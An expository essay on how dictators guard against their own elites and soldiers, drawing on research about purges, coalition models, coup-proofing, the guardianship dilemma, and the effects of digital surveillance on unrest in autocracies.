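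It is hard to say when Stalin's position became secure. Boix and Svolik date his sole rule to the end of the 1936–38 purges. Baturo (2025), in *Personalization and Elite Rhetoric*, notes that Soviet leaders' speeches credited him with every achievement, particularly from the early 1930s. Baturo treats such praise as both a result and a sign of concentrated power, which would put the change several years earlier. Stalin's former rivals were still alive then, and he had most of them shot between 1936 and 1938.

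In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) count 40 men who joined the Politburo, as full or non-voting members, between 1919 and 1952. Only 12 were alive at the end of 1952, and 17 of the others were executed with the Politburo's approval. Some of these 17 had earlier voted to execute Bukharin and Rykov.

### Who can safely remove whom?

Stalin and his rivals removed one another until only Stalin was left. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that small ruling groups, or juntas, usually end this way. Some member tries to gather power and either becomes the sole ruler or fails and disappears. This repeats until one man remains.

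Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?*, argue that Tullock overlooked the conspirators' fear of one another. As in the earlier example of Stalin and Beria, a group can eliminate anyone less powerful than itself, but nobody will join it if he sees that he would be next. The table adds new cases.

| Members' powers | Who remains | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | Any two could remove the third, but the weaker of the two would then be next |
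| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | They have 12 between them against 10, and are safe with one another afterwards |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 13 | He outweighs the other three combined |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 | These three are safe with one another, so they drop the weakest |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | All five | Removing 20 would take all the others, and 10 would be next |
| 4, 5, 10, 20 | 20 | The others now have only 19 between them |

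The strongest member of a junta survives if he can defeat everyone else together, or if he is weak enough for some of the others to feel safe with him. Suppose a fourth man joins colleagues with powers of 3, 4 and 5. If his power is between 4 and 5, he and the two weakest remove the man with 5. If it is between 5 and 12, the other three remove him. If it is above 12, he rules alone. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a member may therefore gain by giving up some of his guns.

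A man whose power grew slowly from 4.5 to 13 would have to pass through the whole range in which his colleagues want to remove him. He could not do this if everyone knew exactly how strong everyone else was, as the model assumes. A ruler might manage it if his allies were unsure how strong he was, as in Svolik's model. Stalin's obscurity in 1922 probably helped him for the same reason.

The last two rows show that the death of even the weakest member can free the strongest. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that this happened when Tomsky and another Politburo member, Sergo Ordzhonikidze, killed themselves. They date both suicides to 1937–38 and note that eleven current or former Politburo members were executed within a year. But Tomsky shot himself in August 1936, after prosecutors at a show trial had named him as a suspect, and Ordzhonikidze died in February 1937. Tomsky's suicide was a response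 to the terror, so it is unlikely to have caused it.

The fall of Lavrenty Beria is a better example. When Stalin died in March 1953, Beria became first deputy premier and took charge of the ordinary and secret police. His ally Malenkov became premier. On 26 June Beria went to a Presidium meeting that he thought was routine. Khrushchev, who had organised the plot, accused him of a series of crimes, and Malenkov sided with Khrushchev. Marshal Zhukov then came in with armed officers and arrested Beria. Beria's own men guarded the Kremlin, so the plotters had turned to the army, and the officers waited until night to smuggle him out. A special court sentenced him to death in December.

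If Beria is the man with a power of 10, the model predicts that his three colleagues would stay together after removing him. But Malenkov lost the premiership in early 1955, and in 1957 Khrushchev defeated Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich. The model can explain why the others united against Beria but not why they later split, because it keeps each man's power fixed, while Khrushchev's grew.

The survivors' caution in the model also depends on how much they care about the future. If the members with power 3, 4 and 5 cared almost only about the present, the two weaker members would remove the strongest at once, and the member with 4 would then remove the member with 3. Tullock would be right, and the member left in charge would be neither the strongest nor the weakest of the original three. This resembles Zinoviev and Kamenev helping Stalin against Trotsky, though they may have thought carefully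 about the future and underestimated Stalin.

### Why the remaining insiders cost so little

A ruler who has removed his strongest allies still needs people to run the ministries and the police. Selectorate theory suggests that he can keep them loyal with very small rewards, because a challenger cannot promise them a lasting place. The simplified version by Gehlbach and colleagues can be used to calculate how small those rewards can be.

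Suppose the government's revenue is 100, and 1,000 people are eligible to become supporters. The ruler and a challenger each need 100 of them. The challenger can promise each of his 100 supporters at most 1. But once he is in power he will choose his permanent supporters from all 1,000, so a defector has only a one in ten chance of keeping a place, and the promise is worth 0.1. The ruler can match it by paying each of his own supporters 0.1, which costs him 10 and leaves him 90.

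Now suppose he needs only 10 supporters. The challenger can promise each of his own up to 10, but a defector's chance of keeping a place is one in a hundred, so the promise is again worth 0.1. The ruler pays 1 in total and keeps 99. In general, with revenue R, a pool of S eligible people and W necessary supporters, he keeps

R(1 − W/S)

Each supporter receives R/S, the ruler's resources divided by the number of people eligible to be supporters. With resources of 100 and 1,000 eligible people, each supporter receives 0.1, however many the ruler needs. If only 200 people were eligible, each supporter would receive 0.5, and a ruler who needed 100 of them would keep only 50. A ruler therefore gains by widening the pool of candidates for high office. Stalin's purges opened thousands of posts to younger officials with little following, including Leonid Brezhnev.

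The formula works less well for insiders who are hard to replace. A tank commander whose officers follow him personally is worth more to a challenger than a random member of the pool, so he can ask the ruler for more. A challenger who has worked with the insiders for years may also be able to convince them that they will keep their jobs. In 1964, Brezhnev's colleagues had little reason to fear that he would choose new supporters at random. Selectorate theory also takes the number of necessary supporters as given, so it helps explain why an established autocrat is safe but not how he came to need so few people.

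### Purges in plain sight

On 22 July 1979, six days after he became president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein had a list of alleged traitors read out to an assembly of party officials. Guards led the men away one by one while a camera filmed them. Surviving colleagues then had to join the firing squads.

*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) uses purges to challenge the idea that rulers gain power mainly by hiding what they do. Purges are usually visible, and rulers often want them to be noticed because they frighten others who might be disloyal. Under Svolik's assumptions, allies who could see everything would always respond in time, so the ruler would never attempt a purge. Sudduth therefore needs a reason other than secrecy to explain why allies sometimes let one go ahead.

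Her answer is that they may be temporarily weak. Let p₁ be the chance that a coup would succeed now, and p₂ the chance that it would succeed later if the ruler did nothing. A purge of size c reduces the later chance to p₂/(1 + c). It has no immediate effect, because dismissed officers keep their friends in the army for a while. The allies put up with the purge as long as their later chance is no worse than their present one. The ruler therefore chooses the largest purge that they will tolerate:

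c* = p₂/p₁ − 1

Suppose a coup has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding now and would have a 50 per cent chance next year. The ruler chooses a purge of size 1.5, which reduces next year's chance to 0.5/2.5, or 20 per cent. The allies then gain nothing by striking early, so they wait, and the purge prolongs a weakness that would otherwise have passed. If a coup had a 50 per cent chance now and only 20 per cent later, the allies would do best to strike at once, and a purge would not help the ruler.

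Rulers who move against an ally at the wrong time can fall quickly. In Uganda in 1971, President Milton Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, but most of the army still supported Amin, and he overthrew Obote. In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in 1969 and later dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major Hashem al-Atta, attempted a coup, but other officers refused to join. Nimeiry survived and had al-Atta executed.

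Sudduth tested the argument on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. She searched news archives for purges of military officers and of the civilians in charge of the security forces, and found them in 320 of about 3,200 years of rule. Her main sign that a ruler's allies are temporarily weak is that he has just taken power in a coup. Everyone has seen that he has enough armed supporters to win, so few people will join a plot against him until that information goes out of date.

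The results fit this idea. Rulers who had seized power in a coup were less likely than other rulers to be overthrown in one during roughly their first two years, and more likely to carry out purges during roughly their first five. Revenge alone does not explain this pattern, because Sudduth excluded punishments of officers who had fought against the takeover, and the pattern remained when she also left out purges of people close to the old government. Purges were also more common, and reached higher ranks, when a country's estimated risk of a coup was below its usual level.

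It is less certain that a low risk of a coup caused the purges. The purges may instead have lowered the risk by preventing coups in those early years. Sudduth assumes that purges take time to work, which is plausible for dismissals but less so for mass arrests. Her estimate of the risk also depends partly on how the ruler came to power and how long he has held it, so her two main tests are not fully independent. Still, the results make it hard to argue that rulers purge only when they are desperate.

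Rulers also often concentrate power after surviving a coup attempt. In *The Rush To Personalize*, Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin argue that a failed coup exposes disloyal insiders and shows the others how risky it is to challenge the ruler. They measured the ruler's personal power by combining several indicators, such as control over appointments and the security forces. They then used a method called synthetic control, which compares each country that had a failed coup with a weighted mix of similar dictatorships that had not had one, to estimate how the ruler's power would have developed without the coup attempt.

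Failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil war did not lead to the same sharp increases in personal power as failed coups, which supports the view that failed coups matter because of the information they give about insiders. However, coups may tend to fail against rulers who are already becoming stronger. The comparison group reduces this problem because it has to match the ruler's earlier path, but it cannot match strength that nobody recorded.

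Muammar Qaddafi of Libya is one example. He took power in 1969 with a group of young officers and at first governed through a council of twelve. By 1974 he had given up the premiership and most of his administrative duties, and seemed to be losing influence. The following year, several council members and army officers tried to overthrow him. He reduced the council to five members and abolished it in 1977. He also began to fill sensitive posts in the army and security services with members of his tribe, and later of his family.

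Qaddafi's power grew suddenly, whereas Svolik's model describes growth in many small steps. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) also treat personalization as incremental and extend the idea to elected governments. The same dictator can gain power in both ways. Stalin spent years placing his supporters, which made his later mass executions possible.

Strong insiders may also let a visible purge go ahead because each leaves resistance to the others. An article from 2026 tests this idea, known as free riding, on 2,515 years of autocratic rule since 1946. It measures resistance by attempted coups that would have replaced the ruler but kept the regime. The army attempted fewer such coups where the ruling party was stronger, and party officials attempted fewer where the army was stronger.

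This pattern alone is weak evidence, because officers may be satisfied under a strong party or may fear that the party would side with the ruler. A second test provides stronger evidence. Armies that rely heavily on armoured vehicles find it harder to stage a quick and quiet coup, so party officials should expect less help from them. An increase of one standard deviation in this reliance, a fairly typical difference between armies, was associated with a 12 per cent higher likelihood of a coup attempt by party officials. This suggests that some officials had been leaving coups to the generals.

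### How established autocrats fall

Insiders may still want to remove a ruler who has become too strong for an ordinary coup, but they have to use other methods. *Reshaping the Threat Environment* (Chin, Escribà-Folch and colleagues, 2022), which uses data on all autocracies between 1946 and 2010, found that when a ruler has little personal power, insiders tend to replace him and keep the regime. At moderate levels of personal power, they turn to coups that overthrow the whole ruling group. At the highest levels, even a well-coordinated coup is too risky, and assassination becomes more likely.

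A coup requires many people to trust one another, and an established autocrat has usually made such trust very dangerous. An assassination may need only one bodyguard, but dictators rarely fall this way, and the threat of it is a poor means of enforcing an agreement to share power. Allies who can remove the ruler together can threaten to do so if he takes their ministries and promise to leave him alone if he does not. A bodyguard with a grudge offers no such bargain, so the ruler can respond by changing his guards and staying indoors, without consulting his ministers.

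Stalin died in office on 5 March 1953, four days after a stroke at his country house outside Moscow. His guards had waited for most of the day before they dared to check on him. By the time he died, his colleagues had regained a little influence. Acemoglu and colleagues, drawing on historians of the period, report that when Stalin accused Molotov and Mikoyan of being enemies of the people in the autumn of 1952, other leaders prevented a trial. Because he died a few months later, we can't know whether they could have protected the two men for long.

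Saddam Hussein filled key posts with relatives and men from his home region of Tikrit. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Koga (2013) describes how Saddam removed rivals one after another by accusing them of plotting. According to Koga, rulers who no longer fear punishment by insiders are more likely to start wars, because they are less likely to lose office after a defeat. Saddam invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, and stayed in power even though both wars were disasters. An American-led invasion overthrew him in 2003.

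Qaddafi survived further plots, including one by army officers in 1993. His rule collapsed in 2011, when an uprising spread across Libya and NATO aircraft attacked his forces. Several ministers and commanders deserted him, but only after the revolt had begun. They included his interior minister, Abdul Fatah Younis, who had taken part in the 1969 coup. Rebel fighters, not members of his inner circle, captured and killed Qaddafi that October.

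Three famous cases cannot show that established autocrats are immune to coups, especially since we tend to call a ruler established because no coup removed him. Robert Mugabe looked secure after thirty-seven years in power, until his generals put him under house arrest. A fair test would first measure a ruler's control over appointments and the security forces, as Timoneda and colleagues do, and then look at how he lost power.

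Stalin, Saddam and Qaddafi largely escaped constraint by elites for long periods without advanced technology. They used personnel files, informers, loyal relatives and executions. But all three still needed mass cooperation. Stalin's terror required large numbers of police, clerks and prison guards, and Qaddafi was in mortal danger once enough Libyans stopped obeying him.

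## How do rulers guard against their own soldiers?

Even a ruler who has stripped his party and cabinet of power needs soldiers against foreign enemies, rebels and, when the police lose control of the streets, his own people. An army strong enough to defeat all of these is also strong enough to remove him. If he weakens it to protect himself, his enemies may win. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma.

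Some rulers have controlled their soldiers much better than others. In *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships*, Svolik (2012) finds that soldiers were directly or indirectly involved in about 30 per cent of authoritarian governments between 1946 and 2008. They helped remove or install roughly two of every three Latin American leaders, while the communist governments of Eastern Europe kept firm control of their armies for most of their existence.

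McMahon and Slantchev, in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), doubt that a dangerous enemy makes the army a greater threat to its own ruler. Officers who overthrow a ruler inherit his enemies, so a general has little reason to seize an office that an invader may soon take from him. In their model, the ruler is most at risk when he and his officers disagree about the threat, because he may overestimate how much they fear the enemy and therefore how loyal they are.

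### What soldiers can charge for repression

Police and secret services do most of the everyday repression in a dictatorship, but they lack the numbers, equipment and training to stop tens of thousands of protesters. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012) therefore calls soldiers the repressive agent of last resort. A ruler who relies on them has to give them weapons and privileges, which they can also use against him.

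Suppose a ruler faces a large uprising, and staying in power is worth 100 to him. He has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with the army's help and a 40 per cent chance with only the police. The army's help is therefore worth 50 to him, so its commanders can demand up to 50. If the police alone gave him an 85 per cent chance, the commanders could demand only up to 5.

The commanders have reason to want concessions that the ruler cannot easily take back once the unrest ends. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) argues that they demand more control over their own institution and a say in policy, and threaten to intervene if the government breaks the deal. In Egypt and Syria the armed forces also ran businesses. Svolik compares these to the gifts that Roman emperors gave their guards, and quotes David Hume, who wrote in 1741 that a despot might drive his subjects like beasts but "must, at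 least, have led his mamelukes, or praetorian bands, like men".

Some rulers protect themselves by keeping the army weak. Tunisia's presidents, Bourguiba and Ben Ali, kept theirs small, poorly equipped and out of politics, and personally controlled officers' promotions. Soldiers could not join the ruling party, and when some tried to take part in its 1979 congress, Bourguiba stayed away and dismissed the defence minister. The army helped to put down a general strike in 1978 and bread riots in 1984 and 2008, but it went straight back to barracks each time. Both presidents accepted some danger from mass protests in order to be safer from their own officers, and in 2011 protesters overwhelmed Ben Ali's police.

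Rulers who face constant disorder may have to give the army whatever it wants. In Cuba in 1936, President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticized the military budget and vetoed a bill that would have expanded the army's role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez. Congress expected a coup if it refused, so it removed him. His successor did as the army wished.

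Svolik expects open military intervention to be most common when the threat from the population is moderate. If the threat is small, the army is too weak to intervene, and if it is huge, the government gives way before the army needs to intervene. In between, the government and the army test how far they can push each other, and sometimes one of them misjudges. Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's elected prime minister, forced out an army chief in 1998, when Sharif was popular. In 1999, when he was no longer popular, he tried to dismiss the next chief, Pervez Musharraf, and Musharraf overthrew him. Svolik's data on military interventions support the prediction.

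### Coup-proofing in Saddam Hussein's Iraq

Coup-proofing is the use of measures that make a coup harder. Quinlivan's *Coup-proofing* examines Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia, where rulers relied on special loyalties, parallel armies and several internal security agencies, and funded them well. Saddam Hussein used all of these methods in Iraq.

Saddam Hussein kept the regular army away from the capital and built up a separate Republican Guard. Later he added a Special Republican Guard, the only large military unit he allowed inside Baghdad. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. It makes plotting harder because the commanders of separate forces seldom meet, so a meeting between them attracts suspicion. Plotters may also have to fight the presidential guard, whose officers can expect a new ruler to disband their unit and so have their own reasons to defend the old one.

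Rival armed forces seem to protect rulers more by making plotters fear a fight than by making it hard for them to coordinate. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin compared 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, and found much more evidence of actual or likely resistance by rival forces than of those forces preventing coordination.

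Saddam also had at least five intelligence and security services with overlapping duties. Two watched the armed forces, and the Special Security Organization watched the other services as well as the guards. A plotter had to hide from several agencies that reported separately to the ruler. The head of one agency could not suppress a warning that another had received. Khrushchev had no such protection in 1964, when the head of the KGB was one of the plotters.

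Saddam relied on relatives and men from Tikrit, and other rulers have done much the same. In Syria, the al-Asads favoured members of their own Alawi sect, and Jordan's army prefers to recruit Transjordanians over Palestinians. A relative owes his post to his connection with the ruler and will probably lose it when the ruler falls, so he has a reason to be loyal even if he is no fonder of the ruler than anyone else. Still, Saddam's security services reported plots by officers from favoured tribes, including the Jubur in 1990 and the Dulaim in 1995.

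He moved commanders often, which gave them little time to win a personal following among their troops. He also purged them, which can help a ruler concentrate power as well as protect him. Jin (2024) adds in *Coup-proofing* that a purge shows the remaining officers that the ruler can identify plotters. Jin also counts appointing civilians as interior and defence ministers as coup-proofing, since officers in those posts might help a coup.

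*Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* distinguishes measures that make soldiers less able to seize power from those that make them less willing. Higher military budgets should make soldiers more content and so less willing, but they also buy equipment that soldiers could use in a coup.

None of these measures removes the need to trust somebody. When soldiers tried to seize power in Gabon in January 2019, the police and interior troops helped to stop them, as Jin recounts. But in 2023 the commander of the president's own Republican Guard overthrew him. A ruler who relies on secret police instead of soldiers has a similar problem. *Preventive Repression* (2018) presents a model in which security agents use their importance to gain political influence and take some of the benefits of power from the ruler.

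### Do these measures prevent coups?

In *6+1 Questions*, an interview about her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin (2021) describes the data she collected on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. She used more than 2,200 documents and other sources to find out who supervised each force, how it was armed and where it was deployed, which let her identify the forces that could have fought the army. She included rulers who fell as well as those who survived, because earlier studies had concentrated on the successes.

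De Bruin found that counterbalancing the army with other armed forces makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but does not deter them. In the year after a ruler creates a new force, an attempt becomes more likely. She thinks this is because the army resents losing money and status to the new force. But rulers may create new forces because they already expect a coup, and according to the Strategy Bridge's review, she could not rule this out.

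Whether a new guard makes a ruler safer depends on how much it lowers the success rate of coup attempts and how much it raises the chance of one. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, so a ruler with a 10 per cent chance of facing an attempt in a given year has roughly a 5 per cent chance of losing office to one. If a new guard cut the success rate to 30 per cent, a figure used here only for illustration, the ruler would be safer unless the chance of an attempt rose above about 17 per cent. A guard might therefore be worth having even if it causes moderate resentment, provided that the ruler survives the first year.

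The type of force may matter too. Creating a militia or intelligence service raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while creating a presidential guard or militarized police force had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin's case studies only partly fit this pattern. Rulers in Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and survived, while Mali's president created a militia and was overthrown in 1968. But Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana created a presidential guard, which should have been fairly safe according to the statistics, and the army overthrew him in 1966.

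Using data for 1975–1999, Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) find in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* that dividing the armed forces reduces coup attempts until there are about two equally strong organizations. Further division increases them. They expected the same U-shaped pattern for the success of coups but did not find robust evidence of it.

Researchers often measure such divisions by the effective number of forces, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each force's share of total strength. An army with 80 per cent of the strength and a guard with 20 per cent give 1 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5 forces. Two equal forces give 2, and five give 5. A ruler with a large army and a small guard could therefore expect to gain from strengthening the guard, but not from adding a third and a fourth force of the same size. One plausible reason is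 that two equal forces can block each other, while each commander in a group of five may leave the fighting to the others.

| Study | What it measures | Effect on attempts | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruin | Forces able to fight the army | No deterrence; more attempts the year after a new force appears | Lower |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Division into rival forces | Fewer up to about two equal forces, then more | No robust effect |
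| *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* | Effective number of ground forces | None found | None found |
| *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* | Presence of paramilitary forces | Fewer | Lower |

The last two rows, which Jin reports, come from the same study, so the choice of measure alone can change the answer. To address this, Jin combines several indicators, including the number of security forces, civilian ministers, purges and cuts in military spending, into a single score for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005.

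Other research gives little reason to think coup-proofing is a main influence on coups. Gassebner and co-authors tested 66 proposed causes in 164 countries between 1952 and 2011, using more than three million combinations of them. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out. In a review of De Bruin's book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, one member of that team writes that his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

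Coups became rare in the Middle East and rulers stayed for decades, so it is the region people most often cite as proof that coup-proofing works. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, accepts that coup-proofing ended the chains of repeated coups and gave rulers more time. But it finds that the risk to a ruler remained constant during his longer stay in office.

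Counterbalancing can also make a failed coup more destructive. De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but do so more often when an armed rival force is present. She contrasts a bloodless 1963 coup in the Dominican Republic with one in 1965 that turned into a civil war.

### Loyal men and able men

Saddam chose one of his cousins to command the Special Republican Guard. An Iraqi general told American military researchers after the 2003 war that Saddam picked the man because he was a relative, not clever enough to threaten the regime, and not brave enough to join anyone else's plot.

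*Dictators and Their Viziers* (Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2011) explains why a ruler may prefer less able subordinates. An able subordinate is better at judging whether a plot will succeed, so he knows when betrayal would benefit him. Suppose a plotter approaches a minister whose help the plot needs to succeed. The plot is equally likely to be strong or weak. Staying loyal is worth 4 to the minister. Joining a strong plot is worth 6, but joining a weak one gets him executed, which counts as −10.

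An able minister can tell strong plots from weak ones and joins only the strong ones, so the ruler falls half the time. A mediocre minister can't tell which plots are strong, so he always stays loyal, because joining would bring him 6 if the plot succeeded and −10 if it failed, an average of (6 − 10) / 2 = −2. The threat of execution doesn't deter the able minister from joining a strong plot, because he expects it to succeed. The ruler could offer him more than 6 to stay loyal, but would have no reason to pay once the danger had passed.

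Egorov and Sonin conclude that weak and vulnerable dictators are especially likely to choose mediocre lieutenants, even though they most need good advice. As Gehlbach and colleagues summarize the argument, the risk that lieutenants will betray a dictator limits how well he can defend himself against everyone else.

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, considers how subordinates would fare without the dictator. A good engineer or general can hope that the next ruler will need him too, so he has less reason to take risks for the current one than a man who owes everything to that ruler's favour and has no prospects under another.

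Coup-proofing can harm an army even if its officers are talented. Commanders who move every few months do not get to know their troops, and units forbidden to train or communicate with one another cannot fight well together. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) argue in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* that coup-proofing therefore makes armies perform worse in battle.

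Comparing different countries' armies makes it hard to isolate the effect of coup-proofing, because a coup-proofed army may also be poor or badly equipped. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) reduces this problem by following the same army over time. Iraq fought badly in the early years of its war with Iran, when Saddam controlled his officers tightly. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in February 1986, he let capable commanders keep their posts, expanded the Republican Guard and allowed serious training. In April 1988 his forces retook Faw in about two days. By then Iran was exhausted and Iraq was using chemical weapons on a large scale, so better command was not the only reason for the improvement.

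A ruler may reasonably accept a weaker army to reduce the risk of a coup. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes Article on Coup Prevention in Iraq* describes De Bruin's argument about Nouri al-Maliki, Iraq's elected prime minister, who divided and politicized the security forces before they performed poorly against the Islamic State in 2014. De Bruin considers this rational because a coup has much worse personal consequences for a leader than a weak army does. Maliki lost the premiership that August but soon became a vice-president, a better outcome than most leaders ousted in coups get.

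Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, points out that coup-proofed regimes often have well-armed, well-trained guard units even if they neglect the regular army. Powell argues that these regimes are more prone to rebellion when the risk of a coup is high, because the ruler is then reluctant to send his guards away to fight rebels.

### Soldiers who stand aside

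The usual view of the guardianship dilemma is that a ruler chooses loyal but mediocre soldiers when his population is quiet, and capable ones when he faces a serious uprising. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine, 2022) argues that this view overlooks soldiers' option to stay in barracks and let the regime fall, rather than stage a coup. Professional soldiers are especially tempted to do this because a new government will probably need them, whereas soldiers who are the ruler's relatives can't expect to be kept on.

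An example with invented numbers shows the effect on the ruler's choice. Suppose officers gain 10 if they fight for the ruler and win, and nothing if they fight and lose. Shooting at a crowd lowers both figures by 2, because some officers hate doing it and all may face trial later. If professional officers stand aside, the new government keeps them on, which is worth 6 to them. Officers in a personal army, chosen for their ties to the ruler, get nothing from a new government.

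The professional army would defeat a small uprising 90 per cent of the time, and the personal army 60 per cent. Against a large uprising, their chances would be 70 and 50 per cent respectively. The ruler falls if his army stands aside.

| Uprising | Professional officers: fight or stand aside | Ruler survives with them | Personal army: fight or stand aside | Ruler survives with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
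| Small | 7 or 6: they fight | 90% | 4 or 0: they fight | 60% |
| Large | 5 or 6: they stand aside | 0% | 3 or 0: they fight | 50% |
| Large, led by revolutionaries who would destroy either army | 5 or 0: they fight | 70% | 3 or 0: they fight | 50% |

A larger uprising makes the ruler prefer the less capable army, contrary to the usual prediction. He can rely on professional soldiers to fight it only if they fear its leaders as much as he does. Paine concludes that a competent army often threatens a ruler because it would do well without him, rather than because it might stage a coup.

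The Arab uprisings of 2011 fit this argument fairly well. Bou Nassif finds in *Endgames* that earlier coup-proofing influenced what officers did that year. Syria's Alawi officers had reason to think that they and their community would suffer if al-Asad fell, and they fought for him. Egypt's generals let President Hosni Mubarak fall and then tried to write their privileges, including sole control of their budget, into the new constitution.

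Officers can misjudge how a new government will treat them. Iran's generals declared the army neutral in February 1979, which finished off the Shah's regime, and the revolutionaries began executing generals within days. Loyal officers are not always enough to protect a ruler, because they need their soldiers to obey orders to shoot. When rebels advanced on Damascus in late 2024, many of al-Asad's badly paid soldiers left their posts.

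Much of the officers' leverage therefore comes from the ruler's need for men who will repress. They can demand concessions for shooting at a crowd, or bring him down by refusing, only as long as he has no other way to do it. A ruler with a much better police force, or with autonomous weapons he controlled himself, would have to concede far less to them, but he would still have to worry about the armed people closest to him.

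## Has digital surveillance changed the danger from insiders so far?

Khrushchev's colleagues had to sound one another out for weeks before they removed him in 1964. The KGB could have listened in, but its chief was one of the plotters. A ruler today can use software to read messages, track phones and search bank records. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites an estimate that East Germany's secret police had one spy for every 66 citizens. Few dictatorships could build such an organisation, but many can now buy the technology abroad and train a small group of officials to use it.

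Researchers have mostly studied whether digital surveillance keeps the public quiet, and the evidence on that is fairly good. There is little evidence on whether it protects a ruler from his inner circle, and no published study has clearly measured its effect on coups.

### What surveillance could do to the bargain

The most obvious use of surveillance against insiders is to catch them plotting. Suppose each plotter has a 5 per cent chance of giving the plot away, through a careless message, a phone's location or an odd payment, and better monitoring raises that chance to 20 per cent.

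| People in the plot | Chance it stays secret at 5% risk each | Chance it stays secret at 20% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 6 | 74% | 26% |
| 12 | 54% | 7% |

These numbers are invented, and careful generals can avoid some monitoring by leaving their phones at home. But monitoring does the most harm to plots that need many people. A coup usually needs several commanders, while a bodyguard acting alone remains nearly as dangerous as before. Insiders who think the ruler is listening will also avoid conversations that might show them how many colleagues share their doubts.

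Boix and Svolik argue that a council makes a regime more stable because it gives the ruler's allies access to the information he has. Surveillance instead widens the information gap, because the ruler learns more about his allies without revealing more about himself.

Surveillance could also reduce the favours a ruler owes his insiders. Army commanders can demand a lot in return for putting down an uprising that the police cannot handle. If the police can arrest the organisers before anyone marches, the ruler seldom needs the army's help and can offer less for it.

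But preventing protests might make a coup more tempting. Insiders who fear the crowds have a reason to stay united, because an open split could bring people out and cost all of them their posts. If surveillance keeps the public at home, insiders can replace the ruler with less risk to the regime they hope to take over.

### Effects on the public

Frantz and colleagues built an index from six expert ratings of how governments censor, monitor and shut down social media and the internet. They then compared changes in each dictatorship's score with changes in protest there between 2001 and 2017. A one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, reduced the chance of any anti-government protest in the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points, a modest effect given that the usual chance was 58 per cent.

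Torture and political killings tended to increase as digital repression grew. Frantz and colleagues think this is because governments had a better idea of whom to target. In Egypt, for example, the government planted software on dissidents' phones and used what it found to choose whom to arrest. A ruler who relies on violence still needs people to carry it out, so surveillance may reduce the favours he has to grant by less than the theory suggests.

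Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police surveillance system that reached some places earlier than others. Xu compared changes in counties that had the system with changes in counties still waiting for it (a difference-in-differences design). The first phase included population databases, internet monitoring and identity checks at hotels and stations. About 40 of China's prefectures had finished it by 2005. Counties in those prefectures went on to spend 11.6 per cent more on public security than the others. The estimated increase is 3.6 per cent under a second method, which allows for the possibility that earlier spending influenced where the system went first.

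The second phase added street cameras. Police in the pilot counties arrested about 0.1 more political activists per county each year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. The gap had closed by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most activists or the rest had learned to hide.

Spending on welfare and agriculture also grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system. The total shortfall in social spending was about 60 per cent larger than the extra spending on security, so a shift of money between the two budgets cannot explain all of the shortfall. Xu argues that a government able to identify its most determined opponents has less need to buy off everybody else.

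Xu uses "co-optation" to describe this welfare spending on pensions, hospital beds and support for farmers, though other scholars often use the word for favours to elites. The data do not cover payments to ministers or generals, and the security budgets exclude the army and the paramilitary police. Xu suggests that surveillance probably makes rulers less reliant on soldiers and so lowers the risk of a military takeover, but leaves this for others to test.

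In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with local police contracts for facial recognition. Police bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest led to a rise in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.35 to 0.38 when the calculation used only the unrest that local weather helped to predict.

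Beraja and colleagues tested whether the purchases worked by looking at times when the weather made unrest more likely. The same weather produced less unrest where the police had already acquired more facial-recognition technology. Similar technology used by banks, hospitals and schools had no such effect, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run cities.

Police agencies that had bought more of the technology later hired fewer people and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is direct evidence that a regime can replace some mass cooperation with machines, at least in police work.

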